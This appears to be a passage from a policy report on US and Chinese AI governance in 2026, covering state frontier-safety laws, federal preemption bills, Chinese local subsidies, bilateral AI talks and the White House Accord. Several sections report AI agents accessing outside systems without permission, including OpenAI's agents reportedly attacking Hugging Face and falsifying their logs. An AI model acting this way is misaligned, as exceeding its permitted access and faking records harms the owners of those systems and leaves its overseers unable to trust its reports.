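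Informal pressure was more effective. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes White House pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah. In the better-documented Utah case, HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much like SB 53. It also required child protection plans for popular chatbots. In February 2026 a White House office told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

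Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. His win is weak evidence of voters' views on AI, since they had other reasons to choose between the candidates, but opposing the White House on AI evidently did not keep him from winning. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

### From a freeze to a floor

The closest Congress came to a compromise was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released in June 2026. It combined new federal duties with a three-year freeze on state laws (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft's transparency and audit duties would have expired with the freeze unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*).

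A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge state laws in court. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would preempt state law so broadly that it would be harmful overall.

Obernolte and Trahan replaced the frontier part with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them as sponsors. The bill has three levels of duties, and each higher level includes those below:

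| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual compliance audit; registration |
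| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion in three years | Continuous assessment by a federally licensed outside organisation |

The FRONTIER Act would count spending as well as revenue, so it would cover some companies earlier than California's SB 53 does. A laboratory that earned $200 million a year and had spent $2 billion would avoid SB 53's heaviest duties but count as large under the FRONTIER Act. The bill's maximum fine is also higher, since it allows $1 million for each day a violation continues.

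The licensed assessor must judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a harder question than that of an annual compliance audit, which checks whether a company has done what its framework promised. The assessor must report at least every six months, and must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

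The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, which no state law allows anyone to do. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewing an order would require a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. These orders would also be the only way federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June 2026, the Commerce Department probably could not have used export controls for that purpose against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

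In exchange, the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risks. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still apply their general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, and protect minors.

The preemption clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) refers broadly to AI developers and "an AI model", while the federal duties apply only above 10²⁶ operations. A state might therefore be blocked from requiring incident reports from a smaller developer, even though no federal rule covered that company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report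 violations, which California's SB 53 does.

Preemption would therefore not necessarily speed up AI. The July bill would replace three fairly similar state laws with stricter duties and a federal power to stop a model. For supporters of caution, the risk is that an administration might never use that power, and the states could no longer respond.

On 19 November, after that month's elections gave Democrats control of both houses of the next Congress, Trahan proposed "floor" preemption instead. This would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. If the federal deadline for an incident report were 15 days, for example, a state could keep a 72-hour deadline but not a 30-day one.

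Other cases would be harder to judge. One state might require an audit every six months by any accountant, and another an audit every two years by specialists with full access to the model. Someone would have to decide which rule is more protective, and the answer isn't obvious.

Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan also wants rules on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own successors largely without people. Developers would have to disclose such work and have it audited. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and she might go ahead without him. She would still need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. An override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, and Democrats will have about 259 and 56.

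### Is the patchwork a serious burden?

Technology companies object that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimates that federal preemption would save the US government about $600 billion through 2035, though $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

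At a debate on 1 December 2026, the CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave a more convincing example of conflicting state laws. Some require websites to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information websites could use to do so. He argued that small businesses suffer most from such conflicts and might withdraw from some states (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

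The example does not fit the frontier laws well. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, and New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. A company with the money to build a frontier model can afford to send the same incident report to three states. Fiefia, at the same debate, accepted a federal role on catastrophic risks that cross state lines but wanted states to keep control of matters such as child safety and fraud. The two sides would then disagree about less than their public positions suggest.

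### What had legal force by December 2026

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Binds frontier developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; main duties start in January 2027 | Will bind frontier developers |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits start in 2028 | No audit duty yet |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Replaced in May 2026 | None |
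| Executive Order 14365 | In force | Binds federal officials; cancels no state law |
| White House framework | Request to Congress | None |
| FTC policy statement | Proposal | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Before the House | None; lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first |

The White House spent a year and a half trying to remove state AI laws without securing a statute or a court ruling against any of them. It did contribute to the failure of Utah's bill and perhaps to Colorado's retreat. It may also have discouraged other states from copying SB 53, but there would be no record of bills that nobody introduced.

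### Why Chinese cities compete for AI companies

Chinese provinces have the legal power to write AI rules before the national government does, and they have mostly used it to attract companies. Superiors judge local officials largely by growth and measurable targets, and a successful AI company brings tax revenue, skilled jobs and prestige. The long property slump has made such companies more valuable to local governments, which used to earn much of their income by selling land. After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, officials and newspapers in other cities asked openly why Hangzhou had produced it and their own cities had not.

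Local governments also control much of the money. Their share of China's public spending on science and technology rose from 48% in 2007–2011 to 59% in 2015–2016, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation. By the end of 2018, more than 20 provinces had issued AI policies in response to the 2017 national plan. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million Chinese documents and found that policymaking in general had historically been highly decentralised.

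Some cities act before the central government. Beijing's municipal government published an AI Plus action plan in July 2024, a year before the State Council's opinions. Others promise to meet national targets early, as Chongqing did by moving the 70% adoption target up to 2026. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, describe both central and local governments as taking a collaborative approach, and dispute the common picture of a purely top-down system.

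### Vouchers, funds and local regulations

In December 2024, Shenzhen announced up to 500 million yuan a year in compute vouchers for companies that rent chips to train models. The vouchers cover up to half of a contract, or 60% for a startup, with a limit of 10 million yuan per recipient. A startup that rented 8 million yuan of computing could get 4.8 million back. If every recipient got the maximum, the yearly budget would support 50 recipients, so the vouchers are more useful for small and medium-sized projects than for training a frontier model.

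In July 2025, Shanghai announced a billion yuan (about $140 million) of vouchers, with 600 million for computing, 300 million for using models and 100 million for training data. That is less than a sixth of what Virginia gave up in one year through its data-centre tax exemption. The two programmes support different things, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that Chinese local governments always spend more.

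Chinese cities invest more directly in AI than American states do. Shanghai set up a 22.5 billion yuan AI fund in 2024, more than a third the size of the national AI fund created the following year, and Shenzhen has a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics. An American state that grants a data centre a tax exemption does not normally become a part-owner.

Shenzhen and Shanghai also passed China's first local AI regulations in autumn 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both regulations have "promotion" in their titles. Shenzhen, which has unusually wide lawmaking powers as a special economic zone, lets companies try out low-risk products for which no national or local standard exists, if the products meet international standards. Shanghai told its departments to list minor violations that they would not punish.

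Both regulations also contain provisions that could delay a product. Shenzhen calls for assessment of high-risk AI applications before use. Shanghai provides for a list of high-risk products and services, which would have to pass a compliance review. Both regulations leave the important details to later rules, and neither sets a threshold for frontier models. No Chinese province is known to have a counterpart to SB 53.

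The local rules that most clearly slow AI down apply to self-driving cars and data centres. A Beijing city regulation in force since April 2025 requires companies to road-test self-driving cars in stages before using them commercially. The city also planned to charge data centres more for electricity from 2026 if they used over 1.35 units of power for every unit that reached their computers. The aim was to manage energy, as in Texas, but Beijing chose to penalise waste rather than pause approvals. Provincial offices of the CAC can also delay a chatbot, but they do so under national rules.

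### Beijing's warnings

Competition between cities can waste money even when each city acts sensibly. Suppose a company plans to open a laboratory in one of two cities, and each offers it 10 million yuan. The winning city pays, but the country gains no extra laboratory. If the losing city then tries to attract the next company by building a data centre that sits half empty, even more money is wasted. American states have the same problem when they compete with tax breaks.

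In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. The NDRC promised the following month to prevent disorderly competition in AI, and in 2026 both repeated their concerns about computing centres. Beijing has also set some binding limits. Since August 2024, national rules on fair competition have restricted local subsidies and tax breaks for selected companies. In January 2025 the State Council told local governments not to set up investment funds to lure companies from elsewhere.

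Meanwhile, national leaders kept encouraging local officials to use more AI. The Carnegie Endowment reports that after DeepSeek's success, they pressed local governments to deploy it faster across critical infrastructure. Officials can meet that demand with a number in an annual report, but duplicated investment may not become visible until they have moved to other posts. The warnings are therefore likely to work best where Beijing controls the money or the permits.

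Beijing wants its provinces to spend more efficiently, which is not caution in this report's sense. A province that merged three idle data centres into one busy one would speed AI up. Washington, by contrast, complains that the states regulate too much. Both national governments want to discipline their local governments in the name of faster progress.

### Are local governments becoming more alike?

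*AI Policy Models in China and the United States* concluded that local policies in the two countries were converging while national policies diverged, according to a summary by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026). The paper, by Lin Zhu, Wilson Wong, Alfred Wu and Minqiang Zhu, appeared in the *Journal of Comparative Policy Analysis*.

They analysed 200 official documents from 2016 to July 2024, including plans, executive orders and strategic directives. Besides the two national governments, they compared eight regions:

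| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI regions | California, Virginia | Beijing, Guangdong |
| Less developed regions | Montana, South Dakota | Qinghai, Ningxia |

The four researchers read the documents for goals, methods and the organisations involved. They also used software to find recurring terms and words that appeared together, such as "government", "university" and "industry".

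Wealth and technological capacity mattered more than the political system. California and Guangdong both cultivated universities, technology companies and talent, while Montana and Qinghai both had modest, general plans. The researchers attribute this to local governments having more freedom than outsiders assume and facing the same practical problems, such as retraining workers and improving public services.

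This is plausible for policies that promote AI. Shenzhen's vouchers and Virginia's tax exemption both make computing cheaper to attract companies. But word patterns are a weak measure of what a government does. A Guangdong plan backed by a large fund and a Californian report with no budget could both mention universities and industry in the same paragraph.

With only two regions of each type per country, it is also difficult to separate the effect of wealth from the other differences between Guangdong and Qinghai. The school's summary gives evidence of similarity but not of convergence, because it doesn't show whether California and Guangdong were further apart in 2016 than in 2024.

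The sample also ends too early to include the most important local differences. Since July 2024, California and New York have passed binding laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and Illinois has added audit requirements. Chinese local governments have announced more vouchers, funds and adoption plans, but no comparable duties for frontier developers. The two countries' leading regions still look alike in how they promote AI, but they have moved apart on frontier safety, mainly because American states have become more cautious.

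## How do the two governments deal with AI abroad and with each other?

Between October 2023 and November 2024, the US and Chinese governments endorsed several of the same statements on AI, while their domestic rules had little in common. They stopped doing so when Donald Trump returned to office. Talks resumed in 2026, mostly between the two countries alone.

### Common statements in 2023 and 2024

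Xi Jinping presented China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, twelve days before Biden signed his executive order. It called on governments to test AI systems according to their risks and on developers to keep AI under human control. It also opposed the use of technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to hold other countries back. This was an obvious reference to American chip controls, which Washington had tightened the day before.

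Two weeks later, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether by accident or on purpose. The signatories promised to cooperate on identifying such risks but accepted no obligations. China did not join the smaller group of governments that agreed the next day to work on testing new models before release.

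Each government then led a resolution in the UN General Assembly. The American resolution, in March 2024, was about safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. China's resolution, in July, was about helping poorer countries build AI capacity, and the United States co-sponsored it. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. Neither resolution was binding or covered military AI.

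The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

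The most specific agreement came when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the two presidents had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this its policy in 2022, so the statement was a bigger step for China. The statement included no means of verification, but it covered a particular decision. The other texts of the period were so general that it would be hard to say what would violate them.

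### The split of 2025

In February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. His speech was a clear change from Biden's diplomacy. The refusal itself is weaker evidence of a split over safety, because the declaration contained little about dangerous models and required no concessions from China.

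In July the two governments each published a programme for AI abroad, three days apart. The American one, part of the AI Action Plan, included full-stack export packages. According to Just Security, these were a change from the Biden years, when the government largely left companies to promote their own products abroad. Under the plan, American officials were also to resist burdensome rules and Chinese influence in international bodies.

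Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July. Its 13 points cover infrastructure, data, energy use, standards, safety and help for developing countries, and give the United Nations a leading role. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

The two plans have different kinds of authority. The White House published the American plan and assigned its tasks to particular agencies. China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan through the conference, and Just Security considers it more useful as a sign of where Chinese policy is heading than as an instruction to officials. The Chinese plan is also vaguer about safety, calling for timely risk assessment and graded management, while the American plan names the dangers and the agencies responsible for testing.

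The split became explicit at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

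That same month, however, the United States joined China and more than 80 other countries in endorsing a declaration at an AI summit in New Delhi. The declaration relied on voluntary initiatives, and Kratsios repeated at the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. The United States therefore objects to institutions and rules more than to signing statements.

### What has become of China's organization?

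Along with the Global AI Governance Action Plan, Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), possibly based in Shanghai. According to Just Security, WAICO is meant to be a hub for AI development and a bridge to developing countries. Xi promoted the proposal again that November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea.

At the next World AI Conference, on 17 July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Xi also called there for shared governance rules and technical standards, as reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

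It is less clear how far the organization itself has progressed. To operate, it needs a charter, members, a budget and staff, and the partnerships are not evidence that it has any of these. The 28 partner countries make up about a seventh of the UN's membership and a fifth of the roughly 140 countries that co-sponsored China's resolution in 2024. Many more governments have supported a Chinese text than have entered an AI partnership with China.

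The partnerships may matter more to developing countries than the charter, because a ministry can get training for its engineers and a cheap model in its own language from China without waiting for a new organization or joining one.

### Principle or market share?

Just Security argues that the two governments are competing for global market share and influence over standards, and that their methods have become more alike. Both promote open models and support AI exports. Each also exports some of its politics with the technology. The US AI Action Plan opposes "ideological bias" in models, while Chinese developers train theirs to avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings.

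A position that happens to help a country's companies may still be sincere. Cases where principle and sales conflict are more informative.

The United States gives up sales by offering full-stack packages only to members of its "AI alliance", who must align their export controls with Washington's. A government that wants to buy from both sides might therefore choose China. Giving up these sales serves strategic advantage more than free-market principles. Trump added another obstacle on 20 November 2026, when he said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he carried this out, American companies would struggle to sell some customers a complete package, because the chips would have to go into a data centre that somebody else built.

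China rarely loses customers because of its stated principles. If other countries accepted its opposition to technology blocs, Chinese companies would gain access to American chips and to more foreign markets. Open-weight models can also bring in customers. Chinese developers earn nothing when a foreign company downloads one, but the company may later rent a Chinese cloud service or buy chips that run the model well. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing was courting other countries with open-source AI when it began talks with Washington.

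China has also departed from the principle when that suited it. Xi's 2023 initiative opposed unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, but Beijing's rare-earth rules of October 2025 were such a measure.

Commercial interest explains less about China's position on safety, because binding international limits would restrict Chinese developers as well as American ones, and the Chinese developers are behind. Nobody has yet asked either government to accept such limits, so China's support for them is untested.

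### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump made a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The main result was a promise to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The leaders also agreed to start talks on AI between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

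Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue, but DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain.

When news of the planned talks came out in July, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted them because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China's partnerships with 28 countries. This explanation doesn't fit the dates well, because the leaders had agreed to talks two months before the Shanghai conference. The attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in mid-July also came after that agreement, so it cannot have been the original motive, although it gave both sides more to discuss.

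The first round of AI talks took place in the United States shortly before Xi's return visit, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling it the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism. It was the first official AI dialogue of Trump's presidency, but the two governments had already held one in Geneva in 2024.

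Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Holding the talks within trade negotiations helps because the officials meet often and Bessent can speak directly to Trump. But it also puts AI safety in the same negotiations as tariffs and chips, so either government could suspend the safety talks to gain leverage in a dispute. Bessent's department also helped write the November rule on remote access to chips, so Chinese officials have to discuss accidents in confidence with a department that is trying to restrict China's computing power.

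A group of American and Chinese security experts whose work feeds into official discussions urged both governments to prepare for cases in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation. One government might then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)).

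Trump and Xi then met at the White House on 24 September. Both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi said the two countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI, keep it under human control, and learn from each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other. As in Geneva, China called for cooperation on safety and objected to American restrictions, though it objected more mildly this time.

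### Shenzhen and the two presidents' speeches

The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit and three days after the remote-access rule. It was their third meeting that year, and their public positions on AI differed widely.

In his summit remarks, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called it "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful oversight, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control.

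A day later, back in Washington, Trump sounded much closer to Xi's position. He said that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

Trump's two statements can be reconciled. In Shenzhen he rejected rules that many countries would make and that would apply to American companies. In Washington he accepted an arrangement that involved only the one country he regards as a serious competitor and that would leave him in control of what he agreed to. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Global Times, 2026) reports that he said in the same press conference that whoever wins in super intelligence wins. It also quotes Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, who thinks the United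 States wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological lead.

Xi also wants talks with Washington, but he presents them as part of a wider system in which other countries have a say. The two presidents therefore disagree mainly about who should take part. Neither has proposed any rules, so it's unclear how far they disagree about what the rules should be.

### What did they actually agree?

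The two governments' announcements in September match closely. The November ones barely overlap.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits; next exchange "by November 2026" | A dialogue on AI risks and benefits; next round in November |
| Incident channel (September) | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
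| Terminology (September) | Both sides will say "super intelligence" | The announcement uses "AI" throughout |
| Guardrails (November) | Trump promises "joint guardrails" | Closer communication and coordination; no specific mechanism |
| Military decisions (November) | Bessent describes an agreement in a television interview | Xi says AI must stay under human control; nothing in writing about military decisions |

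The American wording for September comes from a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Each government separately announced the dialogue and the channel in nearly the same terms, which is good evidence that both exist as commitments, but the evidence for the claim about terminology is weaker.

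The "minimum guardrails" for AI reported from the Shenzhen meeting are an intention to negotiate until someone publishes terms. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses the phrase, but BigGo Finance is a market-news site and does not give an official text. According to EconoTimes, the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says that the Chinese side reported a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

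The agreement on military decisions would matter more if it were real and precise. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" the technology makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he said both sides had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. These are different rules:

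- A ship's defences detect an incoming missile and fire automatically. This would break a rule about any military decision, but probably not one about launching major operations.
- A general approves a campaign, and an AI system then chooses targets for three weeks. This would satisfy the rule about launching operations, but not the one about any military decision.

"Involved" could also mean very little. If a system proposed 300 targets an hour and one officer had to approve each one, the officer would have 12 seconds per target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, which gives it a reason to keep human checks short.

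VOA reports that no written statement from after the talks mentions the agreement, and neither government has explained how oversight would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). At a conference in Spain in February 2026, both governments had declined to join 35 others in endorsing principles for military AI, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers more decisions than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the 2024 statement is stronger evidence of an agreement because both governments put it in writing.

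### Did the November round take place?

There is no public confirmation that officials held a separate round of the AI dialogue in November. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and The Korea Times had said that the White House's phrase "the next exchange" probably referred to that meeting. If so, both governments kept their promise. But a few minutes of discussion between presidents would be a poor substitute for a day of talks between specialists, who could compare recent accidents and testing methods.

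The silence is weak evidence that no such talks happened. China's commerce ministry announced the September round within days, and both governments had an interest in showing progress after Shenzhen. Bessent, who had worked on the incident channel, spoke about military decisions when describing the trip's achievements. Officials may still have met quietly, perhaps because the dispute over remote access made publicity awkward.

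Specialists had expected little from the round. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations would allow. He said the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

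### What would make the incident channel work?

As of early December, neither government had said what counts as an incident or what it would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that the two governments would first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents, an agreed threshold for notifying each other, and technical staff.

#### Reporting at home

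According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July 2026, and the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese software platform, no federal law would have required OpenAI to tell Washington, so the US government might not have known about the attack and could not have warned Beijing.

SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so California might have learned of the attack on 4 August, 24 days after it began. It is doubtful that the law would have required a report, because its definition of loss of control requires death or injury. The proposed FRONTIER Act would create a federal reporting duty, so this domestic safety bill could do more for the channel than another summit would.

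China's reporting rules are faster but cover a different kind of event. Since November 2025 the CAC has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour and most other companies to report them within four. These duties fall mainly on the organization whose network was hit. In the example, Beijing would probably have known about the damage weeks before Washington knew the cause, and a false accusation is most likely during that gap. A Chinese laboratory whose agent attacked an American company during an internal test would have a much less obvious duty to report.

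#### A threshold

The experts interviewed by VOA suggest different triggers. Triolo expects one trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The Hugging Face attack would clearly meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. A test based on access allows a warning before anyone knows how bad the damage is, but it would also produce more notifications, each of which might reveal something about a model's abilities or a network's weaknesses. A test based on harm would keep the channel free for emergencies, but the warning might come too late to prevent one.

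Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but the victim often cannot tell at first which has occurred. A government could also launch an attack and then use the channel to falsely blame a runaway agent. To be believed, a government reporting an accident would have to supply evidence, such as the agent's activity logs. OpenAI's agents reportedly falsified logs during the Hugging Face attack, so even an honest government might have trouble proving its case.

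#### Staff and an answer

Triolo suggests that technical staff could work through existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies, but neither country has an obvious choice. The American centre formerly called CAISI had the expertise but no permanent head in November, and its Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, cannot make companies hand over their records. The CAC has more authority but censors the internet, so American companies might object to Washington sharing their data with it. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

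Staff could handle most notifications between themselves. Sisson says an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly, which requires officials who are authorized to wake a president and know in advance when to do so.

The two countries' earlier experience is not encouraging. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined the American defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart by phone. Regular tests of the AI channel, using minor or simulated incidents, would at least show whether the other side responds.

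## How did the two governments answer calls for a slowdown in 2026?

In mid-2026, AI agents that American companies were testing accessed outside computer systems without permission, most notably in the attack on Hugging Face. Employees of AI companies signed an appeal called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to develop its most capable models more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

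Amodei's proposal was specific, so the two governments' responses to it help show how much caution each would accept. An independent evaluator would work inside each laboratory, with an employee's access to models in training, according to Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Checkpoints would apply once a model showed certain dangerous abilities. Amodei also wanted tighter restrictions on Chinese developers. At the same time, he urged Washington to seek international limits with Beijing, according to a Washington Post report summarised by The Insider, a Russian news site.

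### Trump refuses to slow down

On 13 September 2026, Trump warned against slowing down AI and complained that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen, but he did not rule out some guardrails (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). The next day he dismissed guardrails and said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). That month he also phoned Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told him AI would not take over the world and called the whole thing a hoax (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*).

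House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said on 15 September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they built, but he also stressed staying ahead of China. In early October he called the AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, according to *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* in The Business Times.

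Little of the US response was new. In the opening of his June 2026 order on advanced models, published in the Federal Register, Trump credited America's lead partly to his refusal to "stifle" innovation with burdensome regulation. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that in early August officials had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies at the White House to clear up confusion about how the government would treat frontier models.

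### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement whose first deadlines fall at the end of 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI. Each promised four layers of oversight. Suppose an agent breaks out of a test and enters another company's network:

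1. The developer's own controls should detect the break-in. They must cover models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways, as well as cyber, biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks whether the controls worked and makes sure that somebody fixes them.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

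None of the four layers requires the company to stop training the model, or to inform the government or even the owner of the network.

The third layer comes closest to Amodei's proposal, and he signed the accord. But the companies promised only outside assessments of their controls, which would show an auditor much less than continuing access to a model in training. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't set up a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will help write the rules their own auditors use to judge them.

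The fourth layer depends on how independent a board can be, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect Meta's directors. He called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

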